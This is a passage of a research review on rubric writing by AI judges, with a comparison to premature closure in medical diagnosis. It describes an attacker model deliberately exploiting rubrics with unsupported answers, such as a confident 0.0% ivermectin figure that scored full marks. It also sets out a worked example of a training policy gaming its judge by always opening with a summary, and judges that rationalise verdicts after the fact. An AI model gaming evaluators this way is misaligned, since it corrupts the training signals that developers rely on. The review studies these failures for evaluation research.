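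In all three cases the model seems to have assumed the request was a good one and listed what a full response would contain, so a response earns no credit for questioning the request. The researchers picked these three cases as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common this is.

### When the evidence does not support an answer

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested one version of the problem on a larger scale. Each of its 169 tasks has a small set of documents and a question that calls for a conclusion the documents cannot support. In some tasks the evidence is too thin. In others, credible sources conflict, the question has a false premise, or it asks for a complete list that nobody could compile. Each task comes with a certificate that lists the problems an honest answer must acknowledge and the claims the documents do not support.

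The test of a rubric has four steps:

1. A model writes the rubric from the question and the documents. It does not see the certificate, and its instructions do not mention that the question may be unanswerable.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer $a^*$ that should score as high as possible.
3. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses the rubric to score this answer and a prepared honest answer $a_0$.
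4. A verifier, again Opus 5, decides whether the attacker's answer violates the certificate.

The attacker has exploited the rubric if

$$J(a^*)\ge J(a_0)\quad\text{and}\quad a^*\text{ violates the certificate},$$

where $J$ is the judge's score. One question asks for a single percentage, without hedging, for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and give no such probability. A rubric by Claude Sonnet awarded full credit for "0.0%" on one criterion, on the reasoning that there was no trial evidence. The attacker duly answered 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100. The honest answer, that the documents provide no basis for an estimate, scored 36. This rubric did more than omit a requirement. It had a wrong criterion in the place where the right one belonged.

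On the 150 tasks that all eleven rubric writers attempted, the share of rubrics the attacker exploited ranged from 8% for Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 hard tasks, chosen because at least two of three reference models had failed them, the range was 36% to 98%. When Qin and colleagues turned each certificate into a rubric, the attacker exploited none of the 45. So a rubric can reward honesty on these tasks if its writer knows the limits of the evidence. But this result is partly circular, because the same certificate supplied both the rubric and the standard for the verdict.

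The failures were concentrated in a few kinds of task. For three Claude models, the attacker exploited 52% to 60% of the rubrics when the evidence was insufficient, 16% to 24% when credible sources conflicted, and none when the question had a false premise. Models evidently can write criteria that question a request, at least when the documents contradict it, but they have more trouble when the documents don't contain enough evidence. An extra instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rates on the hard tasks from 36% to 22% for Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5.

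Much of this failure depends on which rubric the model happens to write, so it isn't predictable in the way a blind spot is. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, and on 27 tasks the attacker could exploit some of the six but not others. But if a developer samples one rubric and keeps it throughout training, anything that rubric omits by chance stays missing the whole time.

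The rates also depend on which model checks the answers. Qin and colleagues kept the same 45 rubrics by Opus 5, attacks and judge's scores, and changed only the verifier. The share of rubrics found to be exploited was 33.3% with Opus 5 as verifier, 66.7% with Gemini-3.8-Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol. The other two flagged all 15 attacks that Opus 5 had flagged, so they differed from it mainly in being stricter. Nobody knows which is right. One of the researchers had earlier rated 40 other answers without seeing an Opus verifier's verdicts, and agreed with it on 38. But an audit also found prepared "honest" answers that left out things their own certificates require. The 8% to 26% is therefore a result for one verifier, which was more lenient than the other two.

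An attacker that reads the rubric and ignores honesty is also a harsh test. In a small trial with no attacker, a model that had not seen the rubric wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks. On 5 tasks, none of its answers was honest. On the other 13, the highest-scoring answer under a rubric written by Opus was always honest. These rubrics failed mostly when an attacker was searching for their weaknesses.

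### Proposed but not selected

A rubric can lack a requirement because the model never thought of it, or because the model thought of it and a later step discarded it. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) separates these two causes using tasks from due diligence, the review of a company's contracts and records before a deal. Each task has 5 to 17 documents and a list of 58 to 73 criteria written by an experienced practitioner.

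Their system searches the documents in several ways to build a large pool of candidate criteria. One process writes criteria freely. Others go through contract provisions, follow a named party from one document to the next, or start from stated facts. A final process restores figures and names that earlier drafts left out. On four tasks held back from development, the pools contained 336 to 478 candidates and covered 87.6% of the expert criteria, so about 12% were never proposed.

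Nobody wants to grade a memo on 400 criteria, so the system ranks the candidates and keeps the top of the list. It cannot consult the expert criteria, which a working system would not have. For comparison, the researchers also ranked the same pool with the expert list in hand, each time taking the candidate that covered the most expert criteria not yet covered:

| Criteria kept | Ranked without the expert list | Ranked with it |
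|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.445 |
| 30 | 0.243 | 0.816 |
| 60 | 0.349 | 0.876 |
| 200 | 0.722 | 0.876 |

The top 60 criteria in the ranking that a working system could use cover 34.9% of the expert criteria. Another 52.7% are in the pool but ranked too low to make the top 60.

The ranking rule explains a good deal of this. It converts each candidate $c$ into a vector $\phi(c)$ that represents its meaning and scores it by its average similarity to its five nearest neighbours in the pool, $\mathcal{N}_5(c)$:

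$$s(c)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{c'\in \mathcal{N}_5(c)}\cos\big(\phi(c),\phi(c')\big)$$

A candidate criterion scores high if the pool contains several others like it, on the assumption that a requirement that keeps turning up is probably real. Suppose six candidates require, in slightly different words, that the memo state the total contract value, and each scores about 0.9. A seventh concerns a discrepancy between the text, which reports seven retention awards worth $1.85 million, and the schedule, which lists six worth $1.775 million. It scores 0.5 because nothing else in the pool resembles it. The rule selects all six versions of the first requirement before the discrepancy, which may be the most useful item on the list.

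Karkehabadi and colleagues give the same warning about rare but important criteria. A candidate criterion that matched an expert criterion scored higher than one that didn't about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Two methods that asked a language model to prune the pool did worse overall because they removed useful criteria from the tail.

The claim in the paper's subtitle, that ranking rather than generation limits rubric construction, holds for this system. But when the researchers asked the same model, GPT-5.6-sol, to write a rubric in one go, it covered 78% of the expert criteria on average across the three kinds of task. That rubric may have had more than 60 items, but the comparison suggests that the large loss comes from applying one weak ranking rule to a very repetitive pool. A developer who never builds such a pool avoids this problem, but has to worry about the requirements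 the model never proposes.

For those, coverage depends on where the model looks. Each new way of searching the documents added 6 to 10 percentage points of coverage, while more output from the existing searches added at most 1.5. This fits the failure of repeated sampling in *RubricBench*. Of the 30 misses that remained on one development task under a stricter matching rule, 40% lacked a name or a figure, 20% needed knowledge from outside the documents, 15% concerned the memo as a whole, and 25% were in the pool but under the wrong heading.

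Four tasks from one profession are a thin basis for any of these numbers. GPT-5.6-sol also decided which candidates matched which expert criteria, and no person checked its decisions. For each expert criterion, the model looked at the six most similar candidates, and one match was enough. If it wrongly accepted one candidate in twenty, an expert criterion with no true match would still count as covered about a quarter of the time. These errors could exaggerate the gap, because only the ranking that uses the expert list can select every false match.

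### Do different models choose the same criteria?

If models omitted different things, several of them could fill each other's gaps. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) introduced GER-Eval, a framework for examining the criteria that models write for themselves. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, wrote general criteria for four kinds of text: replies to instructions, open-ended dialogue, news summaries and biomedical summaries. Each model used three different prompts for each kind of text, for 60 combinations in total.

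Among the models' criteria, "relevance" came up 55 times, "coherence" 35 times and "accuracy" 30 times, while most other names appeared only once or twice. For dialogue, GPT-4o added creativity, humour and politeness, and Qwen added empathy and knowledge. So the models share a core of general qualities and differ in the specific ones, which is also where the omissions occurred in due diligence and in *RubricBench*. The experiment doesn't show what the models left out, because it measures agreement with human criteria as the share of the model's criteria that match a human one. A list containing only "relevance" could therefore score 100%.

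Two models can also check different things under the same criterion name. When other models applied Llama's criteria to dialogue, their scores correlated with Llama's at 0.67 to 0.90. For biomedical summaries, the correlations were between −0.19 and 0.39, and for "accuracy" they were close to zero. Siro and colleagues conclude that each model has its own "evaluation dialect". The models are from 2024, and newer ones with more medical knowledge may agree more closely.

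*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) reports that average agreement between evaluating models' scores was about 0.24 when each model wrote its own rubric, and rose to about 0.62 when all the rubrics had a common structure. High agreement among judges may therefore come from the shared structure of their rubrics.

Combining lists adds some coverage. On the two due diligence tasks for which Karkehabadi and colleagues had complete outputs, the single-request rubric covered 82.9% of the expert criteria, the pool 89.5%, and the two together 93.4%. The same model produced both lists, so the improvement came from searching differently.

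### Is a human rubric the right yardstick?

All these measurements of coverage treat a human rubric as the standard, but another expert might have chosen different criteria. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* describes its evaluators' independent rubrics as different but valid frameworks. On this view, a model that departs from the human rubric may have no blind spot.

Several results support the objection. In the test by Skalnes and colleagues, an answer edited to pass every expert criterion did not reliably score higher on the generated list either. If the reverse result counts as an omission by the model, this one should count as an omission by the experts, unless the model's criteria are not worth meeting. Zhang and colleagues imply that many are not, since they call every generated criterion without a human match a hallucination, a label that covers 54% to 76% of the generated criteria.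 Yet when they had a model rate how necessary a sample of criteria were, it put only 17.9% of the generated ones in the lowest category, for irrelevant or invented requirements, compared with 10.1% of the human ones. Most of the unmatched criteria were probably reasonable things to check that the annotators had not written down.

The most direct evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, whose system learns its criteria without human-written rubrics, from about 36,600 pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one. A language model proposes criteria that tell the two answers apart. The system then learns how to weight them, looks for pairs it still gets wrong and adds criteria for those. It ends up with 1,024 criteria and picks six for each new question without seeing the answers. On *RubricBench* it was right on 82.8% of pairs, compared with 83.1% for the same judge using the human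 rubrics.

The learned criteria and the human rubrics were both right on 69.6% of pairs. Only the learned criteria were right on 13.3%, only the human rubrics on 13.5%, and neither on 3.7%. A judge using learned criteria can therefore disagree with the human rubrics on more than a quarter of pairs and still be right about as often. In one case, a user wanted a polite email saying that they had no partners yet and would follow up later. The human rubric rewarded completeness and so favoured a long reply with topics nobody had asked for, while the learned criteria favoured the short one.

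But a judge can pick the better answer in a pair without covering all the requirements. The system still scored 81.5% with one criterion per question instead of six, but 64.3% with six equally weighted criteria. Much of its success seems to depend on one or two heavily weighted criteria that predict which answer people will prefer. It also learned from a dataset that supplied some of the pairs in *RubricBench*. The researchers removed examples with overlapping text, but the system may still have picked up the general tastes of the people who rated both sets. One criterion can be enough to choose between two finished answers, but a policy trained on that criterion alone can fail the other requirements without being penalized.

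Sun and colleagues found gaps in the bank of learned criteria that led to errors that the human rubrics avoided. The bank has no criterion for whether an answer did the task at all, so a list of suggestions was ranked above the polished text that a user had asked for. It also has no criterion for asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request, or for whether figures in an answer follow from the data supplied. It was weakest on safety, at 83.8% against 92.5% for the human rubrics, and only 33 of its 1,024 criteria concern safety.

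A mismatch between a judge's criteria and a human rubric is only a reason to suspect a blind spot. The suspicion is strongest for requests that a model should refuse, question or admit it cannot fulfil. There is evidence of omissions there from human annotators, certificates based on documents and the error analysis of a system that never saw a human rubric. However, the verifiers of *ImpossibleRubrics* show that people and models can still disagree about individual answers. Many other criteria appear on only one of the two lists, and nobody has yet shown which of those omissions make answers worse.

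## Why physicians settle on a diagnosis too early

Researchers who study rubrics rarely know for certain which requirements a rubric should have contained. Research on diagnostic error has a firmer standard, because an autopsy or a later test often shows what the physician should have found. Physicians also choose for themselves what to examine, as the newer AI judges do.

### How a first hypothesis directs the search

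In the classic account, which goes back to *Medical Problem Solving* (Elstein, 1978), physicians faced with a difficult case think of a few possible diagnoses early and use them to decide what to find out next. Elstein and Schwarz (2002), in *Evidence base of clinical diagnosis*, describe this way of working as a guided search, because each hypothesis predicts findings that should be present if it is true. Hardly any physician asks every patient the same long list of questions before thinking about the diagnosis. If a patient complains of constant tiredness, a physician who suspects diabetes will ask about thirst and measure blood sugar, while one who suspects depression will ask about mood and sleep. Both can work carefully and still never come across the finding that would have pointed to the other diagnosis.

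Physicians can reasonably start from hypotheses. According to Elstein and Schwarz, experienced physicians form hypotheses quickly, and their hypotheses are better than those of novices, some of whom keep collecting data without ever considering possible diagnoses. In easy cases, experts may simply recognise the pattern without testing hypotheses. But when a case is so complex that the correct diagnosis isn't among the first few ideas, the physician has to rethink the problem, and commitment to an early hypothesis makes that harder.

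Elstein and Schwarz also distinguish thoroughness from accuracy. A physician can collect a lot of data and misread it, or collect very little and interpret it correctly, so a short investigation is not necessarily a bad one.

### Four errors that are easy to confuse

The medical literature names dozens of reasoning errors, four of which involve settling on a conclusion too early. A case from an experiment in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) helps to tell them apart. A 45-year-old lawyer has persistent pain in the upper abdomen. He had an operation for prostate cancer five years ago, and nobody has checked recently whether it has come back. He also drinks heavily, his liver feels irregular, and he has spider-shaped blood vessels on his chest. The correct diagnosis is cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, but his history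 of cancer could lead a physician to suspect that the cancer has returned.

| Error | What the physician does | What might happen with the lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Gives an early impression too much weight and adjusts too little | Still thinks cancer is the likeliest cause after finding the signs of liver disease |
| Confirmation bias | Seeks or acknowledges only evidence that fits the favoured diagnosis | Notices the irregular liver because cancer could explain it, and ignores the blood vessels |
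| Premature closure | Accepts a diagnosis before adequately checking the alternatives | Settles on cancer without considering cirrhosis |
| Satisfaction of search | Stops looking after finding one abnormality | Correctly finds cirrhosis, then overlooks a second disease |

*Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning* (Corrao and Argano, 2022) makes similar distinctions and adds that biases often act together. Unlike the others, satisfaction of search can follow a correct first finding.

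Anchoring and premature closure can even have opposite effects on how much evidence a physician collects. The standard rule for updating a diagnosis $D$ on new evidence $E$ is Bayes's theorem, here in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(D\mid E)}{1-P(D\mid E)}=\frac{P(D)}{1-P(D)}\times \mathrm{LR}$$

The likelihood ratio of a finding is how many times more probable the finding is if the patient has the disease than if not. Suppose a physician initially gives cirrhosis a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and each new finding has a likelihood ratio of 4. Two independent findings raise the odds to 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. A physician who adjusts too little might treat each finding as if its ratio were only 2, and would then need four findings to reach 80%. For this reason, Elstein and Schwarz conclude that anchoring leads physicians to collect more information than necessary. But if the first impression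 is already strong enough to act on, the physician has no reason to collect more, and anchoring leads directly to premature closure.

### What reviews of real errors found

*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) provides the best-known evidence on premature closure. The researchers collected 100 cases of diagnostic error involving internists from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospital quality assurance and voluntary reports. They reviewed the records and, where possible, interviewed the people involved. Ninety cases involved injury, including 33 deaths.

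Seven cases involved only what the researchers call no-fault errors. In the other 93, they identified 548 contributing factors, nearly six per case. Cognitive problems contributed to 74 cases, and system problems, such as poor procedures, teamwork or communication, contributed to 65. From these totals, 46 cases must have had both kinds of problem, 28 only cognitive ones and 19 only system ones. Premature closure was the most common single cause. Faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

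A collection of errors can't show how risky it is to settle early, because it leaves out the cases in which physicians settled early and were right. A simulation study gives a rough idea of how many such cases there may be. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* (Prakash, Bihari and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 70 sessions in which 25 interns treated a mannequin in an emergency, with actors playing their colleagues. In one scenario, a patient was bleeding internally after bowel surgery. In another, a diabetic patient was barely conscious because staff had given the usual insulin while the patient was fasting before surgery.

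Two critical care specialists watched the recordings. They found satisfaction of search in 90% of the 70 sessions, premature closure in 78.6% and anchoring in 75.7%. Yet the interns reached the correct diagnosis in 57 sessions. Premature closure occurred in 55 sessions and only 13 ended without a correct diagnosis, so at least 42 of the sessions with premature closure ended with the correct one.

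The way the specialists scored the sessions may have inflated the figure. One of their two questions about premature closure was whether the intern had failed to consider a thorough range of diagnoses. An intern who immediately suspected low blood sugar, measured it and treated it could lose marks on that question. The other question was about fixing early on a salient feature, which is close to the definition of anchoring, so the reported association between anchoring and premature closure may come partly from the questionnaire. The finding that interns who anchored took longer to reach a diagnosis is harder to dismiss, and delay matters in an emergency even when the diagnosis is correct.

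*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* examined ordinary admissions rather than known errors. Two clinicians reviewed records in random order from five Swiss hospitals and found at least one diagnostic error in 52 of 347 patients. In 40 of the 52, failure to consider the correct diagnosis contributed to the error. Some of the physicians in these cases may have stopped thinking too early, but others might not have thought of the correct diagnosis even if they had continued.

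### A misleading finding at the start or at the end

Reviewers of past cases infer premature closure after the event. Al Essa and colleagues tried to observe it as it happened by measuring how long people spent on a case. If an early wrong idea makes people stop weighing alternatives, they should spend less time on the rest of the case. If the idea competes with other diagnoses in their minds, they should spend more.

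Fifty-eight fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates, who had not yet begun clinical training, each diagnosed 12 written cases based on real patients with confirmed diseases. Four cases contained no misleading finding, four had one at the beginning and four had one at the end. The researchers rotated the versions of each case among students so that nobody saw the same case twice. Students read the history, physical examination and laboratory results on separate screens at their own pace. Two experts scored each diagnosis as correct (1), partly correct (0.5) or wrong (0). They also recorded whether a wrong diagnosis was the one that the misleading finding suggested, such as recurrent prostate cancer in the lawyer's case.

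| Misleading finding | Mean accuracy | Errors matching the misleading finding | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.490 |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.436 |
| At the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.463 |

A misleading finding lowered accuracy whether it came early or late, with no statistically significant difference between the two versions. Reading time fell significantly only when the finding came early, which works out to an average of 87 seconds instead of 98 for a 200-word case. The students read both the history and the physical examination faster, but the differences on the laboratory screen were not significant. Al Essa and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of premature closure and against the idea that early misleading findings trigger competition between diagnoses.

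The late version fits this account less well. A misleading finding at the end produced nearly as many matching errors as one at the beginning, without a significant drop in reading time. Evidently, such a finding can mislead people who have not cut their reading short. The reading times are also averages for each version, so we can't tell from them whether the cases students read fastest were the ones they got wrong.

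Al Essa and colleagues concede that confirmation bias could also explain the shorter times, since students who only want to verify a first idea may read faster. They also accept that their instructions may have amplified the effect, because they asked students to imagine a busy emergency room, work as quickly as possible and bear in mind that first impressions are often correct. Many of the students probably didn't know the diseases well enough to recognise them, since their mean accuracy was only 0.27 on cases without any misleading finding.

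### How a leading diagnosis affects the reading of later evidence

A physician can read all the evidence and still keep a wrong diagnosis by misjudging what the later findings mean. In *Information Distortion in Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments*, Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012) gave 102 physicians three patient scenarios, each with two competing diagnoses and opening information that favoured one of them. The physicians then rated a series of neutral findings, which supported both diagnoses equally. A control group of 36 physicians rated the same findings in random order and outside the scenarios, so they had no leading diagnosis. The physicians who had a leading diagnosis rated the neutral findings as more favourable to it than the control group did.

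In the third scenario, the neutral findings were followed by evidence for the opposite diagnosis. Of the physicians who had initially leaned the way the opening information suggested, 56% stayed with their first diagnosis. That is close to the half or so one would expect if the evidence on the two sides was equally strong and order made no difference. Physicians who distorted the findings more were also more likely to stay with their first diagnosis (odds ratio 1.4, confidence interval 1.03 to 1.79), which is better evidence than the 56% figure.

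Distortion could mean exaggerating the support for the favourite or playing down the support for its rival. Nurek, Kostopoulou and Hagmayer (2014), in *Predecisional information distortion in physicians’ diagnostic judgments*, separated the two by asking for two ratings of each finding, one per diagnosis, on 11-point scales. Let $r$ be a physician's rating of a finding and $\bar r$ the average rating of the same finding by the control group. The two kinds of distortion are then

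$$d_{\text{leading}}=r_{\text{leading}}-\bar r_{\text{leading}},\qquad d_{\text{trailing}}=\bar r_{\text{trailing}}-r_{\text{trailing}}$$

The physicians mostly discounted the trailing diagnosis and hardly overrated the leading one. Compared with a control group, 96 physicians rated findings an average of 0.89 points lower for the trailing diagnosis and 0.20 points higher for the leading one, and the 0.20 was not significantly different from zero. A second study compared physicians with their own ratings a month apart and had consistent results. Individually, 31 physicians in the first study mainly discounted the trailing diagnosis, 17 mainly overrated the leading one, and 48 showed no clear difference.

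According to Nurek and colleagues, the distortion that the 2012 experiment found in family physicians is among the lowest in the literature, which also covers shoppers, salespeople and auditors. The physicians in these experiments also could not choose what information they received. When physicians choose the tests, a leading diagnosis can affect both which findings they obtain and how they interpret them.

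In *Avoiding premature closure and reaching diagnostic accuracy*, Krupat, Wormwood and colleagues (2017) gave four complex cases to 75 medical students, residents and faculty physicians, who could ask for further rounds of information. The first four rounds pointed towards a narrowing range of diagnoses, and the rounds from the fifth on contradicted them. Participants were more accurate if they considered more diagnoses, asked for more rounds and changed their minds when the evidence changed. However, willingness to switch is almost bound to help in cases built to mislead at the start. The experiment doesn't show how much it would reduce accuracy in ordinary cases, where the first impression is usually right.

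### Missing the second abnormality

Satisfaction of search is the best measured of the four errors, because experimenters can place a second abnormality in an image and count how often people miss it. It is also common in practice. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, reports a classification of 1,269 errors discussed at case conferences in a US Army medical centre. In 42%, the radiologist failed to report a visible abnormality. In another 22%, the radiologist found one abnormality and then missed another. In Brady's example, the radiologist reported that kidney cancer had spread to the lungs and lymph nodes, but missed that it had also spread to the pancreas.

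For decades there was only weak evidence that radiologists stop looking because they are satisfied with the first finding, as the name "satisfaction of search" suggests. In *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) review an early test in which radiologists spent as long on chest images with two abnormalities as on images with one, yet still missed more. A first finding may make people look for similar things. In simulated baggage screening, people missed fewer second items when the two items were alike, such as two pistols. The first finding may also take up attention and memory. Participants missed fewer second targets when experimenters removed the first one from the display after it was found. Adamo and colleagues conclude that no single explanation accounts for all the results.

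More recent work makes a better case for early stopping. In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier study of chest scans, which consist of many cross-sections. When the researchers added a conspicuous nodule, readers spent about 9 seconds longer on the sections that contained it and about 12 seconds less on the others. Total reading time did not change significantly, so comparing only the totals would not have revealed the effect.

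In their own experiment, Hollingworth and colleagues hid semi-transparent faces, some fairly easy to see and others hard, in photographs of forests. Each photograph had three versions, with the easy face, the hard face or both, and different participants saw different versions. Participants clicked on every face they found and ended the search when they thought there were no more. Both the 60 lay participants and a smaller group of radiologists missed more of the hard faces when an easy one was also present. They also tended to end the search early after finding an easy face, and those who ended it earliest missed the most. Averages for whole groups, like those of Al Essa and colleagues, can't establish this connection between stopping and error.

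Time pressure may be part of the explanation. Hollingworth and colleagues required participants to average 30 seconds per image, and Al Essa and colleagues told students to hurry. In another experiment, radiologists spent less time on images with two abnormalities, but they had a 30-second limit, and Adamo and colleagues note that time ran out on more than 80% of the images.

### Bias or missing knowledge

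Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues argue in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning* that knowledge plays the central role in diagnostic errors, whereas many authors regard cognitive biases as the root cause. According to Norman and colleagues, a physician who recognises a disease at once relies largely on knowledge from experience, and one who reasons step by step applies formal knowledge. Either way, a physician who lacks the relevant knowledge is likely to make an error.

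The disagreement matters because the two explanations call for different remedies. If biases cause most errors, physicians should do better when they slow down or learn to notice their biases. Trials of debiasing and reflection have tested this. If missing knowledge causes most errors, extra time will not help physicians think of a disease they have never learned about.

The evidence on whether experience helps is mixed. Kostopoulou and colleagues found that physicians with more than ten years in practice distorted findings less than others did, by an average of 1.04 points compared with 1.78. Krupat and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between students, residents and faculty, although the faculty surely knew more. Elstein and Schwarz argue that successful and unsuccessful diagnosticians both test hypotheses and differ mainly in how well they know the subject.

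Graber and colleagues rarely found faulty knowledge, which seems to count against Norman's view, but a reviewer may have trouble detecting missing knowledge from a patient's record. If a physician doesn't know that spider-shaped blood vessels can be a sign of liver disease, the record will show a diagnosis of cancer and no mention of cirrhosis. The record would look the same if the physician knew the sign but had stopped thinking about alternatives. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* also raises the possibility that weak diagnostic skills cause some premature closure.

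Al Essa and colleagues come close to Norman's position, despite the title of their paper. They blame the error on misleading information and regard premature closure as a consequence of the confidence it creates. They add that in other experiments such information had no effect on physicians who knew which findings distinguish diseases that look alike. If that is right, a typical error requires both a misleading finding and a gap in knowledge, and there is no general answer to which of them is the real cause.

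Another objection is that bias itself is hard to diagnose reliably. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, asked 37 physicians to read eight cases and pick out the biases from a list. The outcome implied a correct diagnosis in half of the cases and a wrong one in the other half. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed correct and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They also couldn't agree on which biases were present, scoring between 0.000 and 0.044 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

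Hindsight affects even what people see in an image. Brady describes a review of old mammograms from women who later turned out to have breast cancer. Reviewers who didn't know about the cancer found signs of it in 41% of the images, compared with 75% for reviewers who did know. Graber and colleagues studied only cases they already knew to be errors, so hindsight may well have increased the number of biases they found. Premature closure may still be real, since the experiments on search and distortion compare people's behaviour under different conditions and don't depend on anyone's opinion about what went wrong.

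Settling quickly can also be reasonable. Elstein and Schwarz consider expert reasoning very likely to be right in most cases, and stress that nobody has established how common the familiar errors are. If experts are usually right, a rule against settling early would take extra time with many patients to prevent errors in a few. The extra time can still be worthwhile when the neglected alternative is dangerous. In *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation*, Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney presented 84 family physicians with a patient whose symptoms could have come from the muscles and joints or from the heart. A heart problem could have been fatal, but 47 of the physicians gave only the harmless explanation.

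### What carries over to an AI judge

The comparison between physicians and AI judges is strongest where it depends on the task rather than on human psychology. Any evaluator that can't check everything, and lets an early guess decide what it checks, may never find the evidence against that guess. When the list of criteria is written once per task, the closest medical counterpart is a physician who never considers the correct diagnosis. For example, the rubric for the savings question never required the answer to ask for the missing interest rate.

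Language models may or may not discount the alternatives as physicians do, but developers can check with the methods used to study physicians. They can give a judge the same findings in a different order, or compare its ratings of each finding on its own with the ratings it gives after forming an opinion. They should ask separately how strongly a finding supports each possible verdict, as Nurek and colleagues did. A single rating would not show whether the judge overrates the support for the verdict it favours or underrates the support for the alternative.

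The research on hindsight also applies to people who audit AI judges. An auditor who knows that a verdict was wrong will probably find a bias in the judge's reasoning. A fair audit also includes correct verdicts, and the auditor doesn't know which ones are correct.

Human error rates do not carry over to AI judges. A model does not have to finish before a shift ends, although a developer may limit how much it can read or write. A hospital also has many physicians with different habits, as the individual differences in distortion show, whereas a developer may use one judge to score every answer in training. Any habit of that judge then affects all of the scores in the same direction.

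The most important difference is that a policy in training adapts to its judge, whereas diseases do not adapt to the physician. A physician who settles on a diagnosis after one striking sign relies on that sign usually accompanying the disease. Overlooking cirrhosis in former cancer patients does not make it more common among them, so a shortcut that works this year will probably work about as well next year.

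Suppose a judge approves any answer that opens with a clear summary. An untrained policy writes 100 answers. Fifty of them open with a summary, and 45 of those are good, so the judge's quick approvals are right 90% of the time. Of the other 50 answers, only 20 are good. Because the judge rewards summaries, the policy learns to put one at the top of every answer. If nothing else about the answers changes, the judge now approves all 100 and is right only 65% of the time, although the judge itself hasn't changed. The argument for settling quickly in medicine is that experienced physicians are usually right. That argument is much weaker for a judge used to train a policy, even if the judge was usually right when the developer tested it.

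## How the answer under review shapes the criteria

A feature such as a clear summary can win an answer quick approval, and it can also change what the judge looks for if the judge writes its criteria after reading the answer. Suppose a user asks for a birthday cake recipe for a child with a nut allergy. A criteria-first judge reads the request, lists what a good recipe needs, then reads the answer and marks it. Its list might require that the recipe contain no nuts, give quantities and state a baking time. An answer-first judge reads the request and the recipe together, then writes its list and marks the recipe against it.

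Suppose the recipe gives no baking time, is half about decoration, and suggests leaving a raw-egg icing at room temperature for three days. The criteria-first judge catches the missing baking time but has no criterion about the icing. The answer-first judge can add a criterion about food safety after reading the suggestion. But it may also follow the recipe's coverage too closely and write two criteria about decoration and none about baking time.

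### What each order gains and loses

Sun and colleagues have their criteria-first judge identify the type of task and any stated constraints, sketch what a strong answer would cover and how answers are likely to fail, and then write four to seven questions that it can check separately. They tell it not to invent details about any particular answer. In *RubricBench*, Zhang and colleagues also have judges write criteria from the instruction alone. This keeps the answer from influencing the criteria.

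The drawback is that the list may have little to do with the answers that models give. *RubricHub* (2026) calls this "rubric drift" and warns that criteria written from the request alone can become generic or even refer to things that the task doesn't involve. According to *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), judges that rely on a rubric are also more likely to overlook whatever it leaves out. A judge with a list might therefore miss the raw-egg icing that it would have noticed without one.

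Answer-first systems aim for criteria that fit the answers being judged. *CriticGen* (2026) writes a separate rubric for each answer, based on the failures that answer may contain, and describes what each score from 0 to 5 would mean for it. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) shows the rubric writer a set of answers that the judge will later score. As with the comparisons of Rezaei and colleagues, seeing several answers helps most when they differ, for example when only one recipe states a baking time.

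A developer can get some of the same benefit by showing the writer other answers to the request. *Rubricon* (2026) collects example answers from stronger and weaker models. One reviewing model lists an example's defects, and another lists the information it would still need to be a good answer. The second reviewer looks for omissions, such as the missing baking time, that an answer-first judge can easily overlook.

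In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a sample answer helps models write criteria. Five models wrote criteria either from the question alone or from the question and a sample answer, which a model had generated for this purpose and which was not under review. The sample improved accuracy for all five models on all three benchmarks. For GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy rose from 52.3% to 64.4% on RewardBench 2, a set of answer comparisons. So criteria can become more useful without being influenced by the answer under review. However, a model that writes both the sample and the criteria may leave the same things out of both.

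### Choosing the winner before the criteria

An answer-first judge may pick a winner before it writes any criteria, perhaps because that answer is longer, and then produce criteria and marks that support the choice. In this post-hoc rationalisation, the written evaluation looks like the reason for the verdict but did not influence it.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, argue that the usual way of training judges encourages this. Their judge reads a request and two answers, A and B, and lists criteria. It marks each criterion as a win for A, a win for B or a tie, then names an overall winner. The usual training rewards the judge only for naming the right overall winner. If A is better and also longer, a judge that picks A for its length and then awards it every criterion gets the same reward as one that checked each criterion carefully.

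The researchers first taught a model this format with evaluations written by a larger model. They then trained it further in several ways and tested the results on HelpSteer3, a collection of comparisons with human feedback. The last column measures how closely the judge's criteria correspond in meaning to those in the human feedback. All figures are percentages:

| Training | Correct winner | Correct on individual criteria | Match with human criteria |
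|---|---|---|---|
| Starting judge | 72.75 | 58.62 | 30.18 |
| Reward for the winner only | 74.93 | 54.28 | 27.43 |
| STEP-GRM, the full remedy | 76.68 | 65.75 | 35.25 |
| STEP-GRM without reference rubrics | 76.15 | 63.37 | 28.76 |
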